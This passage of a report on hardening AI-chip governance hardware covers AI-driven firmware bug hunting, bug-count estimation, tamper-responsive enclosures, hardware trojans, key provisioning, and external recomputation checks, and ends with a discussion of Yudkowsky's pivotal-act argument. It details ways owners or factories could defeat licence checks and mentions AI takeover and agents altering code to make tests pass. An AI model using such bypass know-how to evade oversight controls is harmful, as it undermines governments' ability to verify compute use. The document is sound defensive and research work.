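The first condition stops the firmware from reading past the end of a short file. If an agent added only this condition, its test might pass, but a long file would still overflow the buffer. The agent should therefore test the patch with both short and long files, and confirm that the firmware still accepts genuine licences.

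Outsiders usually have only the machine code. They can turn it into readable instructions with a disassembler, or into approximate C with a decompiler. Bajaj and colleagues gave agents a decompiler and found several vulnerabilities in Windows drivers, including some of Microsoft's own, but most of the agents' hypotheses were wrong. The agents did better when the decompiler had recovered variable types and when a model had first given the functions meaningful names.

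### What fuzzing misses

Fuzzing, the older automatic method, runs a program on many altered inputs to find ones that crash it. Most fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep altering the inputs that reach new code. A fuzzer would find the planted bug quickly, because about 99% of the possible values of `n` are above 512.

A fuzzer would do much worse on the code after the signature check than on the code before it. Almost any change to a genuine licence invalidates its signatures, so the firmware rejects the file and the later code never runs. Engineers can switch off the signature check in a test version, but the fuzzer would still miss a reused licence, because reuse doesn't cause a crash. An AI agent can read the rule that no licence works twice and write a test for it.

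Bajaj and colleagues found bugs of both difficult kinds. According to a comment in Apple's XNU kernel, the code should reuse a buffer if it was large enough, but the code reused it when it was too small. The mistake is obvious on reading those lines, yet it lasted from September 2023 to March 2026. To trigger it, a fuzzer would have needed a special test program that sent messages of several sizes. A bug in Linux's networking code appeared only when two threads interleaved within a very short window, and it went undetected through four years of continuous fuzzing. For this bug, an agent identified the related functions and directed a fuzzer to focus on them, which suggests that agents and fuzzers work best together.

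### How good the models are

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the model is given a description of each vulnerability and must produce an input that triggers it. CyberGym therefore tests searching less than Anthropic's figures suggest.

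In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April only to selected organisations. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploit development, which is turning a known bug into a working attack. Its advantage at finding bugs was less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so heavier searching could explain much of the rise. The model found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited library that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the improvement was probably more in avoiding false alarms and judging severity.

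### Bugs in boot firmware and roots of trust

Firmware has received less of this attention than browsers and operating systems, but AI is finding serious bugs there too. Most server makers base their boot firmware on EDK II, which is open source. In November, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) described a critical flaw that an internal research model had found in EDK II. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) traces the flaw to a faulty length calculation from April 2008. Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026) reports that maintainers had revised the code four times since then, and that auditors and fuzzing projects had examined it. Google's AI had found the same flaw independently, and Google's researchers used it in a laboratory to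 bypass secure boot.

The evidence closest to governance hardware comes from *MJOLNIR*, in which MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents to search roots of trust for bugs. They ran the agents on parts of OpenTitan, OpenPRoT and Caliptra. Caliptra, which Nvidia helped to found, is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips.

One agent first summarises the project's design and its deliberate defences. Other agents then audit one file each, and another merges duplicate findings. A sceptical reviewer rejects findings that the source code doesn't support, and another agent tries to reproduce the rest as tests in the project's own simulator. An automatic check disqualifies a test as proof if the agent altered the product's code to make it succeed.

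The summary matters because defences against faults look like mistakes. OpenTitan stores true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 and checks some values twice, much like the hardened licence check. An agent that hasn't been given the reason for this may report the second check as redundant, or fail to notice where one is missing.

Many bugs in roots of trust also cause no crash. Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking the sender's privileges or the memory address the sender supplied. In a chip with a licence check, such a bug might let another component write directly to the allowance register. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, which would stop an overlong copy before it overwrote anything, but in any language programmers have to write the permission checks themselves.

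MacDonald and colleagues tested the system on 34 bugs that Caliptra's maintainers had fixed after the models' training data ended:

| Kind of bug | Total | Found with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Found with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a published advisory | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fixed without an advisory | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Missing protective measures | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 17 |

The best single agent found 7 of the bugs with Flash and 12 with Argon. With Flash, the team's auditors initially found 18, but its reviewers dismissed 8 of them. A manufacturer about to send a design to the factory might therefore pay people to read the rejected findings as well.

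The system also found new bugs. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings, though some may be the same bug found in different runs. Scanning five targets once each produced 27 of these findings, including five in OpenTitan's RTL, and cost $407, or about $15 per confirmed bug, not counting the experts' time.

The experts often disagreed about what counts as a bug. When more than one maintainer judged the same finding in Caliptra's main firmware, they agreed only 51% of the time. One maintainer gave less weight to missing defences that were not exploitable by themselves. This might be reasonable for an ordinary server, but a governance chip's owner can combine a missing defence with a voltage spike.

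### Running firmware without the chip

Agents are much more reliable when they can run the code, but firmware is hard to run without its chip. An emulator has to imitate the processor and every device the firmware communicates with. If an emulated device responds incorrectly, the firmware may stop at start-up or behave in ways it never would on the real chip.

In one of Bajaj and colleagues' tests, an agent reported that a product's firmware used blank Bluetooth encryption keys. To validate its findings, the agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer and recommended models. It withdrew the claim about the keys after captured radio traffic showed that the device never used that part of the code. *FirmPilot* (2026) uses several agents to reconstruct the environment that a device's firmware needs, which could reduce the need for hardware.

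A chip's manufacturer has a large advantage in finding firmware bugs because it has the RTL and can run the firmware on a simulation of the actual circuits before the chip exists. If it gave independent auditors the same simulation, they could spend their time looking for bugs instead of guessing how undocumented devices behave. The simulation would still leave out physical effects such as faults induced by lasers.

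### More bugs than fixes

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models to secure software. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The ledger had gained 4,613 entries since September but only 15 fixes.

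The figure of 217 is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard counts 629 patched findings, still only about one in eight of the 5,087 reported. The dashboard's count is higher because it includes patches from maintainers who never answered the report. *Glasswing* also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

Human review is the bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate bugs, and it now sends unreviewed reports to some projects that ask for them, which shifts the work to their maintainers. Curl's lead developer examined 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much to decide which reports to handle first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude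 rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Companies that own the code can fix it much faster. Microsoft patched more than 1,400 flaws in October and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). It fixed another 1,093 in November, compared with around 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). A chipmaker can also fix its own code while it is writing the firmware, but once it has sold the chips, it depends on other people to install the fix.

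The EDK II flaw illustrates the delay. Google's AI found it in May, the maintainers merged a fix on 15 October, and the server maker HPE issued its first corrected releases between 11 and 13 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Anthropic expects the remaining updates to take months.

Some owners never update their firmware. Most servers contain a management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely. ServerNews' *Уязвимости BMC не устраняются более десяти лет* (2026) reports that thousands of servers are open to attack through flaws in these controllers, some known for more than ten years. Owners of governed chips have even less reason to update.

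### Patching a chip in its owner's hands

Nobody can patch start-up code in read-only memory, so designers keep it small. OpenTitan's read-only code checks the signature on a second stage, which the manufacturer can update and which does much of the remaining start-up work. The signature check, which an attacker most wants to defeat, is still in the read-only code.

Updatable firmware is easier to repair, but rollback protection doesn't make an owner install the repair. The minimum version recorded in the fuses rises only when the chip accepts a new release, so a chip that has never gone beyond release 7 will keep booting release 7 even after later ones come out. The fuses can also run out. If a chip has 64 version fuses and each security release uses one, monthly releases would exhaust them in just over five years.

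If the licensing authority withholds new licences until a chip attests to the latest firmware, an owner with six-day licences and no stockpile must update within six days or lose the use of the chip. But the update may show the owner how to exploit the old release in the meantime, because anyone who compares the two versions of the licence parser will see that the new one limits `n`. Encrypting updates would hide the change but would also prevent owners from checking what they install, which FlexHEG's designers want them to be able to do.

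Finding a bug before tape-out is worth far more than finding it later. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million chips at $30,000 each. A permanent flaw that forced it to replace 1% of them would cost $300 million. Scanning Caliptra's main firmware once with Gemini 4 Argon costs about $31, so a hundred scans would cost about $3,100. Even if experts spent a year checking the results, the search would cost far less than the replacements.

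It makes sense to search for bugs as the code is written. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) suggests, based on evidence from Firefox and Chromium, that vulnerabilities are easier to find in development versions than in stable releases, probably because developers remove the easy ones before release. Three root-of-trust projects already run MacDonald and colleagues' system on proposed changes, and it has examined more than 800 changes in four months.

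### What a search that finds nothing proves

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that if a fuzzer finds no vulnerabilities in, say, 300 hours, this provides little or no evidence about how many remain. The result is more informative if engineers know how good the search is. They can estimate this by planting known bugs and counting how many the search detects, a method described in *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020).

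Suppose the search detects half of the planted bugs, and experience suggests that firmware of this size has four real ones on average. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, a clean search reduces the expected number from four to two. More generally, when a search detects a share p of the bugs and the starting average is λ, k clean and independent searches leave an expected number of

λ(1 − p)^k

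If the number of bugs follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the chance that none remain is e raised to minus the expected number remaining. That chance is about 2% before the first search, 14% after it, and, if the searches are independent, 97% after seven clean ones.

### Estimating the bugs that remain

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count fish, estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose search A finds six bugs, search B finds five, and three are the same. A found three-fifths of B's bugs, so it probably found about three-fifths of all the bugs. The total is then about 6 ÷ 3/5, or ten. The searches found eight different bugs between them, so about two remain. Chapman's version of the formula works better for small numbers:

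N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of bugs that the first and second searches found, and m is the number that both found. In the example, N is 9.5.

The 34 known Caliptra bugs provide a test of this method. Flash found 10 and Argon found 17. MacDonald and colleagues' figures imply that Argon found all ten of Flash's, so m is 10. The formula gives 11 × 18 / 11 − 1 = 17 bugs in total, which would mean that Argon had found them all, but it had missed another 17.

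The estimate fails because some bugs are much easier to find than others, and both models found the easy ones. Most of the bugs without advisories that both models missed required checking the code against an outside standard or following the hardware's state across resets. An error in how the chip restores a work counter after a power cut would be a bug of the second kind.

Repeated runs of one model give a similar warning. Five runs of Flash on Caliptra's main firmware reported 25 different issues, 16 of which appeared in only one run. *Crowdtesting* (2018) gives a formula for such data, the jackknife, which adds to the issues found a correction for those seen only once. With D issues in t runs, of which f₁ appeared once, it is

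N = D + f₁(t − 1)/t = 25 + 16 × 4/5 ≈ 38

Another formula in the same paper, which allows for differences in how easy bugs are to find, gives about 63, which would mean that 38 issues remain rather than 13. Both estimates leave out bugs that the model would never recognise. False alarms raise the estimates, because they rarely recur and so look like rare bugs.

These estimates are better for deciding to continue a search than for deciding to stop. If most issues turn up in only one run, another run will probably find more. If every run finds the same issues, the manufacturer should switch to a different model, a fuzzer or a human team before concluding that the firmware has no other issues.

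*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal verification company Galois, argues that defenders will lose any race to find bugs and recommends proving code correct instead. For most of an AI chip's firmware, searching for bugs is still the only practical option. But the permanent start-up code is much smaller and impossible to patch, so it should be among the first parts that a manufacturer proves correct.

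## Physical protection and trust in manufacture

Proofs and bug searches can show that a design is sound, but an owner can still cut open the chip, and a factory can build something slightly different from the design. A casing has to keep the owner out, and inspectors have to check the factory's chips under microscopes.

### Seals, meshes and keys made from the casing

A secure enclosure can surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server, a rack or a building. The simplest kind only shows that someone has tampered with it. Nuclear inspectors use seals and round-the-clock cameras for this purpose. Petrie and Aarne think both would adapt easily to data centres, which usually have the cameras already. Attackers can reportedly defeat some Cold War seals, but defeating seals on thousands of servers without anyone noticing would be much harder.

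An enclosure that reacts to tampering needs sensors. The most common is a conductive mesh, a long thin wire that winds back and forth through the walls. A circuit inside keeps measuring the wire's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts the wire. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps them running when someone unplugs the server. Petrie and Aarne recommend spreading out many sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable them all at one point.

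Erasing the chip's keys is a sufficient response if the enclosure only has to protect secrets. The licence check relies on no secret in the chip, so an enclosure that protects it has to disable the processor itself. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- **Capacitors** store energy during normal operation and release a damaging voltage into the chip. Manufacturers could add them to existing boards.
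- **Antifuses** are tiny links that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A designer could scatter millions of them through a chip that works only while they are open, but this requires a new chip.
- **Nanothermite** is a reactive material that burns very hot after a small electrical pulse. This method is still experimental.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) can protect a key without a battery. It derives the key from small manufacturing differences, such as the exact electrical properties of each part of the mesh. At every start-up, a circuit measures these properties, corrects for small variations between measurements and computes the key, which decrypts data that the chip needs. If someone drills through the mesh while the power is off, the measurements change and the circuit can no longer compute the key.

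Deriving the key from a PUF might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip, whereas active sensors respond in milliseconds. The key also passes through wires and registers where a probe could read it, unless the only way to reach them is through the mesh. To protect the licence check, the key would have to encrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. But an attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could use it on every chip, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

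### Heat and repairs

Reactive enclosures have mostly protected small cryptographic devices, which produce little heat. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 would give off up to about 86 kilowatts. A mesh between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure also surrounds the cooler, the heat has to leave through the enclosure's wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through metal-coated foam that offers no straight path into the enclosure, and using a radio sensor to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

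Opening an enclosure compromises its protection, so repairs are easier with small enclosures. Suppose 5% of chips fail each year. An enclosure with eight chips would have a 34% chance of at least one failure in a year, and one with 72 chips would have a 98% chance. Designers could include spare chips and never open the enclosure, but to have 72 still working after five years, they would need to start with about 93. A large enclosure also gives an attacker more chips for each successful break-in.

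AI agents are well suited to some of this design work because a program can score each attempt. An agent could simulate the heat flow through hundreds of designs, or adjust a mesh until no drill of a given width could pass through without cutting a wire. There seem to be no published measurements of agents doing this for AI chips. A simulation covers only the attacks that someone has thought to model. An agent could plan a red-team test, in which hired attackers try to break a prototype, by listing possible attacks, cheapest first. People would still have to carry out the attacks with drills and acids, and most attempts would destroy a prototype.

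### What the highest FIPS 140 rating shows

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and level 4 is its highest rating. A level 4 module must detect attempts to penetrate its casing from any direction and erase its keys in response. It must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them.

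The rating shows that a laboratory has tested the casing of a small device that erases its keys. It does not show whether the same protection would work around a hot AI server, whether it would disable a processor in time, or how much a government would have to spend to break in. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters a great deal when a state wants to open many servers. If each one cost $1 million to open, a state could easily open one but would have to spend $1 billion to open a thousand.

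Certified devices can also fail without anyone opening them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, mentions that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high certification.

### Checking that the factory built the right chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit, and it can be tiny. Engineers build chips from a library of standard cells, each performing a simple function. Some of these, called tie cells, supply a constant 0 or 1. Suppose a constant 0 keeps the debug port switched off in the licence-checking chip. Someone at the factory could switch the port on by replacing that one cell with one that supplies a 1. The proof about the RTL would still be valid, but the chip would no longer match the RTL.

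Inspectors can look for such changes by comparing a chip with its design file. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One team made 40 of the 3.4 million cells differ from the design files. The other team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and compared the images with the files. It found 37 of the 40 differences, missing three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced 360 false alarms.

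The microscope took 23 to 53 hours per chip to photograph one or two square millimetres. At the speed achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would take more than three years to photograph a large AI chip of about 800 square millimetres, and AI chips have much finer features. The root of trust may occupy only about a square millimetre, so inspecting that part alone is much more practical.

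Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, improved the comparison by using the positions of vias, the small vertical connections visible in each cell. Their method found all the planted differences. But they also found that some cells with opposite functions can look the same, such as an inverter, which reverses a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs, and in the 40-nanometre library the tie cells for 0 and 1 were indistinguishable.

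Dorschel and colleagues designed a trojan for Ibex, the processor in the OpenTitan root of trust, but didn't manufacture the chip. In the 28-nanometre version of the design, swapping two cells was enough to make every privilege check succeed.

Designers can remedy this before tape-out by excluding the look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues did so for the 28-nanometre design, the circuit grew by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. The researchers expect look-alikes to be more common at smaller sizes, so makers of AI chips would have to test their own libraries. The method also can't detect changes in doping, the impurities that determine how transistors behave. Some microscopes can reveal doping, but using them on a whole chip would be difficult and expensive.

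Designers can also lay out a chip to leave less room for a trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers, in four teams, defended 7-nanometre layouts against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

### What AI adds to chip inspection

Neither of these image comparisons used a neural network. Machine learning is more common in reverse engineering, which reconstructs a circuit from images of a chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers and describes a shift towards machine learning for identifying wires, vias and transistors. One such system, SEM2GDS, converts microscope images into a chip layout, according to *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026).

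It is hard to know how well these systems would work on a new chip. Karadağ and colleagues examined all 30 of the papers' published sets of tools and data, and could reproduce the main results for only seven. They also note that neural networks that denoise the images need retraining for each new dataset.

Faster analysis would save little time. Computation took two to five hours per chip in the tests by Puschner and colleagues, so an AI that did it instantly would have shortened the work by 6% to 12%. AI could be more useful for sorting false alarms. The tests produced 517 across the four chips, and dust or debris caused 161 of them.

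### Detecting backdoors at scale

When imaging destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a factory could alter only some of the chips in a batch. It proposes using a neural network to examine images of each chip's magnetic field, which would leave the chip intact.

If a factory has altered 1% of its chips, inspectors need a random sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of including an altered one. Inspection destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each, the sample would cost $9 million. Sampling works well for detecting tampering with the licence check, because a factory gains very little by disabling the check on one chip in 10,000. It is much weaker against espionage, since a single altered chip in the right server might be enough to spy on its target.

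Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which inspectors don't trust the chip's designer either. They would then have to check three things:

1. **The chip matches the layout that the designer disclosed.** Inspectors remove the chip's layers one at a time and scan each of them.
2. **The layout matches the disclosed circuit.** Inspectors can reconstruct the circuit from the layout. They could also rerun the design software, but this can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores and may produce a different layout each time.
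3. **The disclosed circuit contains no backdoor.** This requires the same formal verification and bug-finding as an honest design, but someone may have hidden the flaw deliberately.

Today's AI assistants can help most with the search for backdoors in the disclosed circuit, because they already find and repair bugs in RTL.

Scanning up to 100 layers in sequence might take too long for inspectors to give a timely warning. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping separate copies of the chip down to different layers and scanning them in parallel. However, examining 300 chips at each of 100 layers would destroy 30,000 chips, worth $900 million.

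Inspectors could save microscope time by scanning only the root of trust and its connections. The connections matter because, as Baker and colleagues warn, a root of trust might be a decoy that isn't properly connected to the rest of the chip. For the licence check, inspectors would have to follow the signal that enables work to the arithmetic units.

### Programmable chips and voting

Another option is to make the guarantee processor from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA leaves the factory as a regular grid of logic cells, and a configuration file loaded later determines which circuits they form. The regular grid might make physical changes easier to spot. Governments could publish the configuration and prove it correct. They could also use many equivalent configurations, so that the manufacturer wouldn't know which cells to sabotage. The configuration would need as much protection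 as firmware.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and taking a majority vote. If a trojan made one of them accept a used licence, the other two would outvote it. This wouldn't help if all three ran firmware with the same bug, and it wouldn't protect secrets, since any one processor could leak them. The circuit that counts the votes would also have to be simple enough to inspect completely.

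### Putting keys into chips

The factory also has to give each chip a private key for attestation, a step called key provisioning. In the simplest method, a secure computer at the factory generates the key, writes it into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for the matching public key. But the factory could keep a copy of the private key, so it is safer for the chip to generate the key itself and send out only the public key for certification.

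A dishonest factory could still rig a chip's random number generator so that its keys are predictable. It could also certify a key that belongs to no chip, and whoever held that key could sign false attestations. Governments could guard against false certificates by monitoring production and comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own list of the chips' public keys, so that anyone can compare the lists.

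Baker and colleagues recommend a way to revoke keys, so that a theft doesn't cause permanent damage. Revocation works only if someone discovers the theft. AI can search the provisioning software for bugs and compare the lists of keys, but examining a finished chip can't show whether someone kept a copy of its key.

The licence check also depends on the licensing authority's public key. If the factory installed its own public key instead, it could issue licences that the chip would accept. This substitution is easier to detect, because the correct key is public and inspectors can compare it with the one in the chip.

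### Checking from outside the chip

Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, doubts that rival states can build an advanced processor that both would trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to develop electronics that both sides could trust, he writes, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He proposes leaving the AI chips untrusted and checking their work from outside:

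1. Optical splitters copy the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together.
2. A device called a network tap receives the copy and sends the inspecting government only hashes of it. The owner computes the same hashes to confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else, and retransmits them to remove any signal hidden in the light or its timing.
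3. The owner stores the original traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it.
4. The inspecting government picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner delivers the matching data to an isolated room in the data centre.
5. Separate computers trusted by the owner, the inspecting government and a third party repeat the AI computation in that room. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

Both sides have to trust only simple optical and analog components, which they can inspect. The room can use untrusted AI chips for the heavy arithmetic. A small trusted computer gives such a chip the inputs but withholds the result that the owner reported, so the chip can't simply return that result.

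The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. After 3,000 random checks without a failure, the inspecting government can be 95% confident that the owner misreported at most 0.1% of the computations.

Recomputation works only if the same calculation gives exactly the same result each time. A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that enforcing this across a data centre would be slow and expensive. Cankaya replied that software for running trained models usually gives repeatable results already. The commenter accepted this but maintained that training is harder to make repeatable.

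False alarms are another problem. If the monitoring software wrongly flags one computation in 1,000 as a forbidden use, 10,000 checks will produce about ten false alarms, and one or two real violations could easily go unnoticed among them. Cankaya's draft calls for an agreed procedure to distinguish errors from cheating but doesn't supply one.

Tests of this approach have begun. The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed with H100 servers, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

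Checking from outside would remove much of the hardening work. The AI chips would not need a trustworthy root of trust, secret keys or firmware proved correct, and nobody would have to seal or image each one. The taps and the trusted computers would still have to be secure, but they can be much simpler than an AI chip. Cankaya cites a research prototype called TrustGuard, which checks a processor's results before they leave the computer and needs only 3,543 lines of hardware code. AI assistants could plausibly help prove a design of that size correct.

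Guards would still have to watch the cables and the people who enter the building, and engineers would still have to block radio and power-line signals that could carry data past the taps. Cankaya considers it more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them.

This approach also does less than a mechanism in the chip could. It detects forbidden work only afterwards, and only in data centres that inspectors know about and can enter. It can't stop a smuggled chip from running, or restrain a government that has expelled the inspectors. Those cases still require a licence check or something like it, in hardware that can resist tampering by its owner.

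## Whether today's assistants are enough

Trustworthy governance mechanisms would let governments agree to slow the development of dangerous AI and check that everyone complied. But one influential argument implies that AI can't contribute much to a task this important until it is dangerous itself.

### Yudkowsky's argument about weak AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, makes the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. In outline:

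1. Within about two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world with AI, several others will be able to do so too.
2. A developer who builds only a weak, harmless AI therefore achieves little, because somebody else will build a dangerous one.
3. Preventing this requires a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop everyone else from building such an AI.
4. No AI that can perform a pivotal act is weak enough to be harmless.

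Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is burning every GPU in the world. He doesn't recommend it and uses it only to show roughly how much power such an act requires. An exception to step 4, which he calls a "pivotal weak act", would have to be something that a harmless AI could do, that would prevent any other AI from destroying the world, and that people couldn't do without AI. Yudkowsky claims that nothing meets all three conditions.

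He also rejects the idea of letting a powerful AI draw up a plan that people check before anyone carries it out. He argues that if people needed the AI to find the plan, the plan relies on facts they don't know, so they can't foresee all its effects. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner but wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold.

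### Chip hardening as a possible exception

Hardening governance mechanisms looks like a candidate for a pivotal weak act. Nobody would need to burn GPUs if no GPU could be used in a large training run without permission. People can also rely on an AI's proofs without understanding them.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls for faster work on verification in a 2026 report. The report responds to a letter from over 1,300 employees of AI companies, who asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" the automation of AI research. IFP argues that without better verification, governments would have to rely on crude measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, and "pacing" could come to mean a complete pause. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes building verification into AI chips, which could then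 block the training of a model above a certain size without a valid licence.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a 2025 blog post, comes closer to answering the question directly. Its author bets that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it can cause a catastrophe. The post describes an arrangement in which an AI may affect the world only through code that it has proved meets people's specifications. It also recommends hardening infrastructure in general, partly because this would slow an AI takeover.

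Chip hardening nevertheless fails two of Yudkowsky's three conditions. People could do it without AI, and Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a major FlexHEG project at $10 million to $100 million. Hardened chips also wouldn't prevent anything by themselves, because governments would still have to agree on rules and apply them to nearly all advanced chips. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that even an agreement among powerful actors only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere, since dangerous AI keeps getting easier to build.

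A delay could still be very valuable. Critics of Yudkowsky's list argue that a pivotal act may not be the only way to prevent dangerous AI, and that limited AI systems could greatly speed up research. But faster research doesn't make governments act. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disputes much of the list, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people may not agree about the danger until it is serious, and that the world might respond unproductively even if they did.

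Chip hardening is therefore not a pivotal weak act in Yudkowsky's sense, but AI could make it more useful by getting it done sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of the work AI can do and how much of the delay has causes other than the work itself.

### How much work there is

Petrie and Aarne divide the development of FlexHEG into four projects and estimate the effort for each:

| Project | Main tasks | Person-years |
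|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | Analyse existing hardware (2–4); design an open-source processor (10–40) | 12–44 |
| Record of computations | Create a language for describing AI workloads, and ways to check the descriptions (20); translate chip programs into it (4) | About 24 |
| Automatic rule checking | Check simple rules (4); explore more sophisticated ones (10 or more) | 14 or more |

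The total is about 52 to 92 person-years, with no firm upper limit. More sophisticated rules could take longer, as could trying to improve on the best existing enclosures. Combining the four parts and testing the whole system would add work. The estimates date from April 2025, so they are based on much weaker AI assistance than engineers have now.

This is a small project for a chipmaker but a large one for the people who currently work on verification. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, there are barely 50 of them in the world. If they all worked on nothing else, the four projects would take one to two years. AI assistants could be especially valuable in such a small field because training more specialists takes years.

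The assistants are best suited to designing the processor and translating chip programs, where proofs and tests can catch most mistakes. Those tasks account for 14 to 44 of the person-years. Even if AI did them without any human effort, 38 to 48 person-years would remain. AI can help with much of that work too, but people will need longer to judge the results.

### How long it would take

Labour accounts for only part of the delay. If manufacturers build the mechanism into new chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. They also estimate, from Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips, that the old generation would stay useful for developing leading AI systems for a further 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new one launches. AI can shorten the design work, but owners will keep using their old chips until they have enough new ones.

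If design takes d years, replacement takes r years and AI makes design s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

(d + r) / (d/s + r)

However large s becomes, this factor can't exceed 1 + d/r. The table applies the formula to the shortest and longest estimates:

| | Shortest estimate | Longest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 year | 4 years |
| Replacement of old chips | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
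| Total without AI | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |
| Total if AI makes design five times faster | 2.9 years | 4.7 years |
| Total if AI makes design instant | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Maximum speed-up | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |

The limit is about 2.5 times with a long design phase and quick replacement, and about 1.3 times with a short design phase and slow replacement.

The fivefold row roughly matches the speed-up that Lean FRO reported for verifying Move's borrow checker with early-2026 models. Even instant design would save only another ten weeks to ten months. This is a strong reason not to wait for better AI before starting on new chips, because a year's wait would be longer than the time better AI could save.

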